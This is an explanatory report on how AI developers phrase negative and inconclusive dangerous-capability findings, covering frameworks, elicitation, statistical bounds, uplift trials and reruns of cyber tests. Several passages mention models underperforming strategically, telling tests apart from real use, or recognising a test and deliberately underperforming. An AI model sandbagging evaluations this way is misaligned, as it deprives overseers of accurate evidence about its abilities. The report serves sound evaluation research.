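# How AI developers word negative and inconclusive findings about dangerous capabilities

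## Capability thresholds, tests and the kinds of verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. In these tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, a developer tries to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or automate AI research. It then publishes a verdict. Sometimes the developer gives a plain no, and sometimes it says only that it "cannot rule out" the ability or has "not yet determined" something about it. To judge such a statement, a reader has to know what threshold the developer set beforehand and what it had promised to do in case of doubt.

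### Frameworks, thresholds and model reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published one by April 2025, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though some legislators have begun to write parts of them into law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

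A framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat on a par with the most dangerous known agents, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,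 has a threshold similar to OpenAI's High for biology and chemistry. It covers systems that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such weapons.

When a capability threshold uses a word like "meaningful" or "significantly", someone has to decide which test score corresponds to it. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the hardest parts of the process.

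OpenAI's test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In practice, the result can be a narrow release. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, rated it Critical, and gave access only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These rules are from version 2, dated April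 2025, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic grades its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, it trains models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guards against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Under the stricter ASL-3, as Anthropic described it in May 2025, automated classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls protect the weights. Anthropic at first also promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now separates its own plans from its recommendations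 for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

Verdicts usually appear in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to give its test results and conclusions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many of these reports omit basic details of how the developer ran the tests, and they propose a reporting standard to fix this.

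### What the tests can pick up

Developers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so most of the evidence comes from proxy tests, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. A typical proxy test is a set of questions about why a virology experiment went wrong, where none of the viruses is a known bioweapon.

The score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. For instance, they might let the model reason step by step before answering, or take the best of several attempts. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound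 on what people may later get out of the model.

Tests also become saturated when models score so high that the tests no longer separate safe from dangerous levels of ability. If last year's harmless model got 96% on a biology quiz and this year's gets 97%, the quiz can't show whether the new model is dangerous.

The most direct evidence is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other resources, such as internet search. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a mock laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 of another 50 complete it with the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Such trials take people, time and money, so developers run them far less readily than automated quizzes.

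The conclusion a developer may draw from a score depends on whether the test can rule an ability out or rule it in. On a rule-out test, a low enough score is strong evidence that the dangerous ability is absent. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of danger and a reason to test further.

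A rule-in test has to be hard and realistic, so that a high enough score is strong evidence that the model has the ability. For example, if novices could carry out a faithful simulation of an attack from start to finish with the model but not without it, the developer would have little reason to doubt that the model has the ability.

There is a wide gap between an easy test that a model passes and a hard one that it fails or that nobody has run, and a capable model can stay in that gap for a long time. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to fix their cut-off scores before running a test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose where the gap falls to suit the result.

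A developer can also argue for safety without a fixed cut-off. It can show that a new model scores below an older one the developer already considers safe, or that the model leaves some necessary step of an attack, such as hands-on laboratory work, as difficult as before. The Frontier Model Forum points out that in the second argument, experts may have picked the wrong step, and a model that is useless for that step may still help with another.

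### Four kinds of verdict

A **negative verdict** is a statement that a model does not reach a threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", referring to the company's threshold for automated AI research. Such a statement leaves open how far below the threshold the model is and how sure anyone can be, which may matter more than the verdict itself. Anthropic partly addressed this by adding that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

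In a **non-rule-out verdict**, the developer says that it cannot exclude the possibility that the model reaches the threshold, but does not claim that it does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote about Astra, a model then still in preparation: "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Taken literally, this describes the limits of OpenAI's evidence and is compatible with either a 5% or a 90% chance that Astra was Critical, though OpenAI narrowed the range a little by citing strong performance in preliminary tests as the reason. Twenty-five days later, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. The August wording did not imply this outcome and would also have fitted a model that later turned out to fall short.

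An **inconclusive verdict** is weaker still. The developer reports that the evidence does not settle the question, in wording that does not commit it to a decision. Anthropic began its statement on whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection with "We have not yet determined whether". Readers learn that the inquiry is unfinished, but not which way the evidence leans, what result would settle the question, or when to expect one.

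A **precautionary designation** is a developer's decision to treat a model as if it had reached a threshold, although nobody has established that it has. In the same announcement, Anthropic called this "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". The developer states which safeguards it will apply, but not how likely it thinks the model is to be dangerous. Outsiders cannot work out that probability from the safeguards, because a cautious company might act at a probability that another would ignore.

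Developers often combine these four kinds of verdict. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. These companies combined a non-rule-out verdict with a precautionary designation. The headline "company finds its model can help build bioweapons" would replace both with a positive finding that none of them made.

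### What happens when the evidence is weak

The default rule in a developer's framework determines whether an unsettled question leads to any safeguards. The rule has two basic forms: an exclusion rule, which requires safeguards unless the developer has ruled out the danger, and a demonstration rule, which requires them only once the developer has shown that the danger exists.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards if models reached capability thresholds and also, in Anthropic's summary, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". The company had introduced the idea behind the second condition in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the thresholds.

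OpenAI's framework is closer to a demonstration rule. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. But the group can also ask for deeper investigation and weigh evidence beyond the scores, and work on safeguards is to start when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. The framework is therefore not a pure demonstration rule, though "appears likely" still requires much stronger evidence than "not yet excluded".

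In a hypothetical test, a developer gives its model 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. It decides beforehand that a score below 60 would be strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and that a score of 85 or above would be strong evidence that the model has it. The model scores 72. Under the exclusion rule, the developer must add safeguards because the score is not strong evidence that the ability is absent. Under the demonstration rule, it need not add them because the score is not strong evidence that the ability is present either.

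| Result | Exclusion rule | Demonstration rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52, with thorough elicitation | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 52, but the testers never let the model reason step by step | Safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 72 | Safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 91 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The row with poor elicitation shows the most important difference between the two rules. A badly run test cannot exclude a dangerous capability, so under the exclusion rule the developer has to add safeguards it may not need. Under the demonstration rule, the same test triggers no safeguards. The exclusion rule gives developers a commercial reason to test well, but unfortunately also a reason to call a doubtful result conclusive.

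The exclusion rule also has drawbacks, because safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers may sometimes affect harmless queries. As models improve and tests saturate, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, so the rule will eventually require safeguards on nearly every leading model, including some that did not need them. How much that matters depends on how one weighs hindering a few biologists against a small chance of mass death. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar comparison about testing, saying that developers may choose to examine too many models in depth because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

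Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the company to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it "concludes" that a model in the report crosses the threshold for automated research. Doubt about whether a model crosses the threshold does not by itself trigger this requirement.

### Ability, risk and the need for safeguards

Two developers can also publish similar-sounding verdicts about different things. OpenAI's framework has separate columns for what a model can do, what harm might follow, and which safeguards the company should apply, and a verdict may be about any of these.

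OpenAI's August statement on Astra was about ability. Anthropic's verdict on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about the need for safeguards. The company determined that the model "did not require the protections of the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place.

A model may have a dangerous ability and still pose little risk, because the developer blocks the relevant requests or because the materials for a weapon are hard to get. The need for safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully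 raise the overall risk.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability usually supports conclusions about its risk and its need for safeguards. If a model really cannot help a novice make a weapon, it adds little risk by that route and needs no safeguards against it, although it may add some risk in combination with another model that has complementary strengths. OpenAI argued this way in April 2025, when it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. But a finding of low risk does not show that a model lacks the capability, because the model may be dangerous but well safeguarded, in which case the finding holds only while the safeguards remain effective.

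## What a negative test result can exclude

When a developer says that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its evidence is usually that the model did badly on a test. Suppose a model scores 52 on the laboratory-troubleshooting test discussed earlier, which has 100 questions and a cut-off of 60. The developer has to use this score to estimate the best score anyone could get from the model, then infer what the model could do for someone in a real laboratory, and then judge whether that falls below the capability threshold. Each step needs an assumption that the score cannot confirm.

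### From a score to a verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out these assumptions. It reduces the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a common procedure, in which the developer acts if a model can do certain proxy tasks. An unstated premise of this procedure is that if evaluators can't get the model to do well on these tasks, it probably has no dangerous capabilities and is safe to deploy.

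Testers can infer a model's best achievable score from its actual score only if they elicited the model well. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to show this when the concern is misuse by people, because testers can have advantages the public lacks, such as a version without safety training. For a model that might cause harm while acting autonomously, there is no human attacker to outdo, so testers would have to come close to the model's true limit. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to show that testers had done so. One difficulty is that a model may underperform strategically. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

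Using a negative test result to conclude that a model would not help in the laboratory assumes that the model needs the tested skill to do the dangerous thing. Suppose a model is bad at diagnosing failed experiments but good at steering a novice to a method that rarely fails. It would score badly on the troubleshooting test and still be of real help. A model may also fail a hard rule-in test and still be able to cause harm, because the test may require more skill than causing harm does.

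The last step, from real-world ability to the threshold, assumes that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to the harm. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry covers any meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, whereas a virology test covers one part of one route. Evaluators make this assumption when they choose what to test, so it is easy to forget by the time they have the scores. For misuse, they need to be confident that they can find the routes malicious people would find. Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumption much harder to defend for autonomous systems, since a model may notice routes that humans do not.

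If a developer gives each of the three assumptions a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false lies between 10% and 30%, depending on how much the failures overlap. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI systems, uses the sum (here 30%) as a conservative upper bound when the overlap is unknown. If any assumption is false, the developer no longer has a reason to call the model harmless, though the model may still be harmless.

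Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they say, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests, and development of high-risk systems should stop. This rule is demanding because, by their own account, developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) has a more graded version, in which institutions rely on a measurement only as far as it warrants, and the evidence they need depends on how severe and how reversible an error would be. The graded version fits better with how evidence normally works, because a doubtful assumption weakens a test result without cancelling it. But developers can't tell how much the result is weakened if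 they have no idea how doubtful the assumption is.

Developers sometimes extend a negative result to models they have not trained yet. They test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and take the absence of a precursor as a sign that the dangerous ability is not imminent. This adds the assumptions that the precursor must come first and that developers will have time to run a test after it appears and before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to establish either assumption.

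### What a run of failures rules out

Even if all the assumptions hold, a model may fail a test by bad luck. This matters most on long, expensive tasks, which testers may run only a few times.

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n straight failures is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

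p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of 10 attempts at a task, a tester can exclude, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 26%. If it fails all of 100 attempts, that bound falls to about 3%. *R-BED* gives 29, 299 and 2,995 attempts without a success as the numbers needed to push the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many attempts.

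Ten failures in a row do not rule out a success rate of 10%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. In fifty attempts, the same model would almost always succeed at least once. How worrying this is depends on how easily the user can repeat the attempt and recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can run the model fifty times overnight and will know when it has worked. A novice with fifty different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, might need years to find out which.

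Tasks with several stages complicate the arithmetic. Testers can test each stage separately by starting the model from a prepared state. Google DeepMind researchers did this in 2024 with a four-stage task. Two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every stage, and the researchers put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same results to calculate how many single-stage attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but 10 if it keeps the stages it has completed.

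An invented example shows why the answers differ so much. A model has a 5% chance of success at each of four stages and gets 20 attempts in total. If a failure erases all progress, the model needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.01%. If it keeps its progress, any four successes will do, and the chance is 1.6%, more than a hundred times as high. The second case seems closer to a real computer intrusion, where attackers can often keep access they have gained.

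Both calculated limits also depend on assumptions that the ten failures can't confirm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that no stage is easier in real use than it was from the prepared state, and that no stage can be bypassed. They also assume that there is no hidden common cause of success, such as a prompt that unlocks every stage at once. If there were, successes would occur together, and multiplying four small probabilities would give far too low an answer. They cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from stages can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

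Attempts may also fail to be independent for more ordinary reasons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful output, where many prompts come from the same few templates and a model tends to respond alike to all prompts of one family. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a hundred attempts carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3% to roughly 10%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound. By this reasoning, a hundred probes from an expert count as a single trial if each is shaped by the reply to the one before.

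Developers can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2, an early model, that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The relevant rate is per response, because users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that this rate can't be calculated from the published figures.

More attempts don't make up for bad elicitation. If the testers gave the model a broken tool, it may fail all 1,000 attempts, and the upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate will be correct only for the model with that broken tool.

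### How far a result should change a belief

Turning an upper bound on a success rate into a probability that the model is dangerous requires knowing how plausible the danger was before the test, and how often dangerous and harmless models would each produce the observed result.

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator initially believes there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, as if it had been picked at random from 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous and 700 are harmless. After seeing a test result, the evaluator asks what share of the models with that result are dangerous.

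| Result | Dangerous models with this result | Harmless models with this result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes a saturated test | 297 of 300 (99%) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 32% |
| Fails a very hard test | 240 of 300 (80%) | 693 of 700 (99%) | 26% |
| Fails an easy, necessary task after good elicitation | 6 of 300 (2%) | 665 of 700 (95%) | 1% |
| Fails the same task after poor elicitation | 120 of 300 (40%) | 665 of 700 (95%) | 15% |

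If a model passes the saturated test, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous rises only from 30% to 32%, which hardly justifies running the test. A failure would lower the estimate to 4%, but only 73 of the 1,000 models fail. Failing the very hard test also changes the estimate little, because most dangerous models fail it too.

The easy task gives by far the strongest evidence of absence. A dangerous model should almost never fail it, so when a model does fail, the evaluator can drop from 30% to about 1%. This is the calculation behind a rule-out test, and it is very sensitive to elicitation. If sloppy testing makes 40% of dangerous models fail, the same low score leaves a 15% chance of danger. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these two cases apart. (Developers and outside testers have sometimes rerun a test with better elicitation and obtained a different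 answer, so the poor case is not merely theoretical.)

The conclusion also depends on how likely the evaluator thought the capability was before the test. Someone who began at 5% would end up at about 2% even after the badly elicited test, and someone who began at 60% would still be at 39%. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same model report correctly and disagree about whether it is reassuring.

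A developer therefore most needs to know what share of dangerous models would fail its test. Kaur proposes estimating this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. If the testers' procedure brings out the ability in the reference model nearly every time, a new model's failure is evidence that it lacks the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

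How much a failed attack lowers the chance of danger also depends on how often the attack succeeds against safe models. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack procedures that both succeed against 90% of dangerous models. The first succeeds against 10% of safe models and the second against 85%. Starting again from a 30% chance of danger, a failure of the first procedure lowers it to under 5%, but a failure of the second lowers it only to 22%, because the second succeeds almost as often against safe models as against dangerous ones.

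Positive controls have limits. There may be no reference model for an ability that would be new to the world, which is when a developer of the most advanced models would want one. A reference model that cooperates with the test also makes the test look more reliable than it is if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the main points are easy to check by hand. They are harder to apply because they require failure rates for dangerous and harmless models, which in most cases will be guesses.

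### When a trial finds no significant difference

Uplift trials compare two groups of people, and the result is a difference with an error margin. The difference is statistically significant if one at least as large would rarely occur by chance if there were no effect. When it isn't significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one, particularly if the trial was small or few people succeeded.

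The largest published laboratory trial of this kind shows how easily the two get confused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right reagents from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

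The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

The result doesn't rule out that the models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With one more success in the first group, both groups would have had the same number of successes.

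Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. But other results also suggest a benefit. People with access to the AI models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. The best single guess from this trial is that the models helped somewhat.

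The upper end of the interval is about 2.6, so an uplift larger than that is unlikely for these models and these people. The trial doesn't exclude a doubling. When planning it, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a factor of 2.1, so the interval still includes the effect they designed the trial to detect.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, which reduced the trial's power. Power is the chance of finding a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. Using the observed success rates, Hong and colleagues calculate a power of 36% for an effect that doubles the odds of success and 73% for one that triples them. Even if the models had doubled the odds, the trial would have found "no significant difference" almost two times out of three.

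Medical researchers who want to show that two treatments are equally good face the same problem. Before the trial, they set an equivalence margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. For dangerous capabilities only the upper side counts, because the concern is that a model makes novices better at building weapons. If a developer had declared in advance that a threefold uplift was the smallest that mattered, the pooled interval from this trial would support a negative verdict, but with a twofold margin it would not. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which looks for a benefit, and they do not formally claim equivalence. They write in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That is fair if "substantially" means more than 2.6 times,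 but a reader could easily take it to mean less.

Tighter bounds require larger groups. If 6% of people succeeded in both groups, bringing the upper end of the interval below 2 would take roughly 250 people per group by the usual approximation, and bringing it below 1.5 would take roughly 730. Easier tasks, or partial credit for intermediate steps, would need fewer people, but a developer would then face the problem of proxy validity again and have to argue that these results track success at the dangerous task.

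The trial also has limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. More practised users might have got more out of the same systems. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. They caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025 and, as of October 2026, are several generations old.

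### Three types of assessment and the claims they support

The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial and advised on parts of its design, sorts developers' assessments into three types. The types differ in cost, realism, and what a developer may say after a negative result.

| Type of assessment | Negative claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative | The new model is no more capable than an older one | The older model's verdict, and tests that track the dangerous ability |
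| Bottleneck | The model leaves a particular obstacle in place | The obstacle being necessary, and good elicitation |
| Threat simulation | In this simulation, the model raised success by no more than a stated factor | The realism of the simulation, and the number of trials |

The bottleneck assessment is closest to the inference Barnett and Thiergart describe. If the bottleneck (laboratory skill, for instance) is real and the model doesn't remove it, the risk stays low even if everyone gets the model. Developers often use expert performance as the cut-off, and the Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when a model approaches expert level. The finding can also become outdated, since a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's.

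In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of an attack in a safe form. The developer no longer has to guess which obstacle matters, because the simulation includes all or many of them. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to this type, although it kept the tasks separate. The Forum advises caution about negative results here too, because a slightly different scenario or a larger sample might have revealed a danger. Simulations can also overstate the danger, because their organisers provide a goal, a laboratory and materials, which removes difficulties that a real attacker would face.

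A relative assessment, which compares a new model with an older one already deemed safe, is much quicker. It consists mostly of automated benchmarks, and a developer can finish it within days.

Even if the comparison is flawless, its conclusion can be wrong because it depends on the verdict about the older model. Suppose the older model still had a 15% chance of being dangerous after all its tests, as in the example with poor elicitation. If the new model has exactly the same abilities, the chance that it is dangerous is also 15%. Running another fifty benchmarks on both models would make the comparison more certain but would not change the 15%. Readers can easily miss this uncertainty because the new model's report may mention only that the older model was "safe".

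The argument also depends on why the older model was judged safe. The Forum allows two versions. In one, the older model was safe without safeguards, so the developer can claim that the new model also lacks the dangerous ability. In the other, the older model was safe only because of particular safeguards, and a similar new model will get the same ones. If the developer gave the older model a precautionary designation because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, only the second version is available. The developer may then say that the new model needs no stronger safeguards than the older one, but it has no basis for saying that either model lacks the ability.

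Small gains can also add up. The Forum considers it acceptable for a model to score modestly higher than its predecessor without a deeper assessment, as long as it appears far from any threshold. But if five releases in a row each score 4 points higher than the one before on a biology test, the fifth is 20 points above the last model examined in depth, even though no single increase looked alarming. A developer can avoid missing this increase by always comparing new models with the last one it assessed thoroughly. The Forum says many developers may also set in advance an increase in performance or a period of time that triggers a full assessment.

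Some new abilities also don't show up in the comparison. A model that has learned to operate a computer or interpret images from a laboratory bench may score lower than its predecessor on a written biology test and still be more useful to an attacker. In such cases, the Forum recommends asking experts whether the new ability changes the risk.

A relative assessment can draw on good evidence about the older model as well as bad. If the older model has been widely used for a year and skilled people have tried hard to get dangerous help from it without success, this also counts in favour of a similar new model. A lack of known attacks counts for less, because very few people attempt such attacks.

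The other two types sometimes need such comparisons. Threat simulations are so costly that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every release, and applying the results to comparable models. To rely on the trial by Hong and colleagues for a model released in late 2026, a developer would first have to show that the model is no more useful to a novice than the models of mid-2025.

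## Tests that were rerun and gave a different answer

A model may get a low score because it lacks an ability or because the test didn't bring the ability out. Rerunning the test with better tools, more attempts or harder questions can help show which. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about the safety practices of AI companies, collected several cases in which a second measurement gave a very different result in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He calls his examples cherry-picked and thinks public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show how far a score can move, but they can't be used to estimate how often tests are wrong.

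Reruns that confirm a result attract less attention. Anthropic twice measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. The model roughly doubled the average score in both groups. But both trials used the same task, so any flaw in it would have affected both results.

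### Tools and room to reason

The largest change in a score was on *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests from Meta (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Bhatt and colleagues asked language models to exploit flaws in short, artificially generated programs. In the buffer overflow tests, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, and a longer input spills over into neighbouring memory. The model has to work out how long the input must be to change a particular value there. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored 0.05 out of 1, and most models scored 0. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from these and similar results that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

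Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reran the tests. Meta had put the whole program in the prompt and asked for only the answer, so the models couldn't reason in writing or try anything out. Glazunov and Brand first repeated the test with that prompt. They then used a system called Naptime, which let the models reason over up to 16 steps and gave them a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. A program checked each solution, so it was reasonable to count the best of several attempts.

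| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Stein-Perlman describes this as a rise from 5% to 100%, which combines two changes. Tools and reasoning alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.71, and allowing ten attempts instead of one raised it to 1.00. Extra attempts without the tools made little difference. With Meta's prompt, the models found only partial solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts the models made.

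Meta's prompt had also hidden a large difference between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo look almost equally weak in the first two columns, but only GPT-4 Turbo improves much with Naptime. A model needs some skill to use a debugger, so better elicitation doesn't raise every score. Even the rerun probably underestimated the weaker models, because its prompt never told them to look for a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

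On another set of tests, in which the model has to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Part of the increase came from an unintended weak point that made some of the programs easy to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They had also installed a more sensitive crash detector, which by itself doubled the score on a single attempt with Meta's prompt.

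The rerun removed much of the evidence for Meta's conclusion without showing that the conclusion was false. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Much of the work on real software is finding the right place to look, whereas a test program always contains a flaw and the model has the information it needs to reach it. Stein-Perlman agrees that the dangerous ability was absent and objects only to Meta's reasoning.

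The rerun tested models from OpenAI and Google, so it provides no second score for Meta's Llama 3. But Stein-Perlman wrote in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies model evals* (2025), that Meta went on to use the same method and merely listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers wrote that Llama 3 405B "doesn't have breakthrough exploitation capabilities", although it had outperformed the comparison models on an exploitation task. If Stein-Perlman is right about the method, that test couldn't support the statement, though the statement may still be true.

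### Two testers, one set of tasks

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported results on four tasks from RE-Bench, a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tasks are research engineering problems that would take a skilled person two to eight hours. A score of 0 matches the solution the model is given at the start, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, which Anthropic called "well below human performance".

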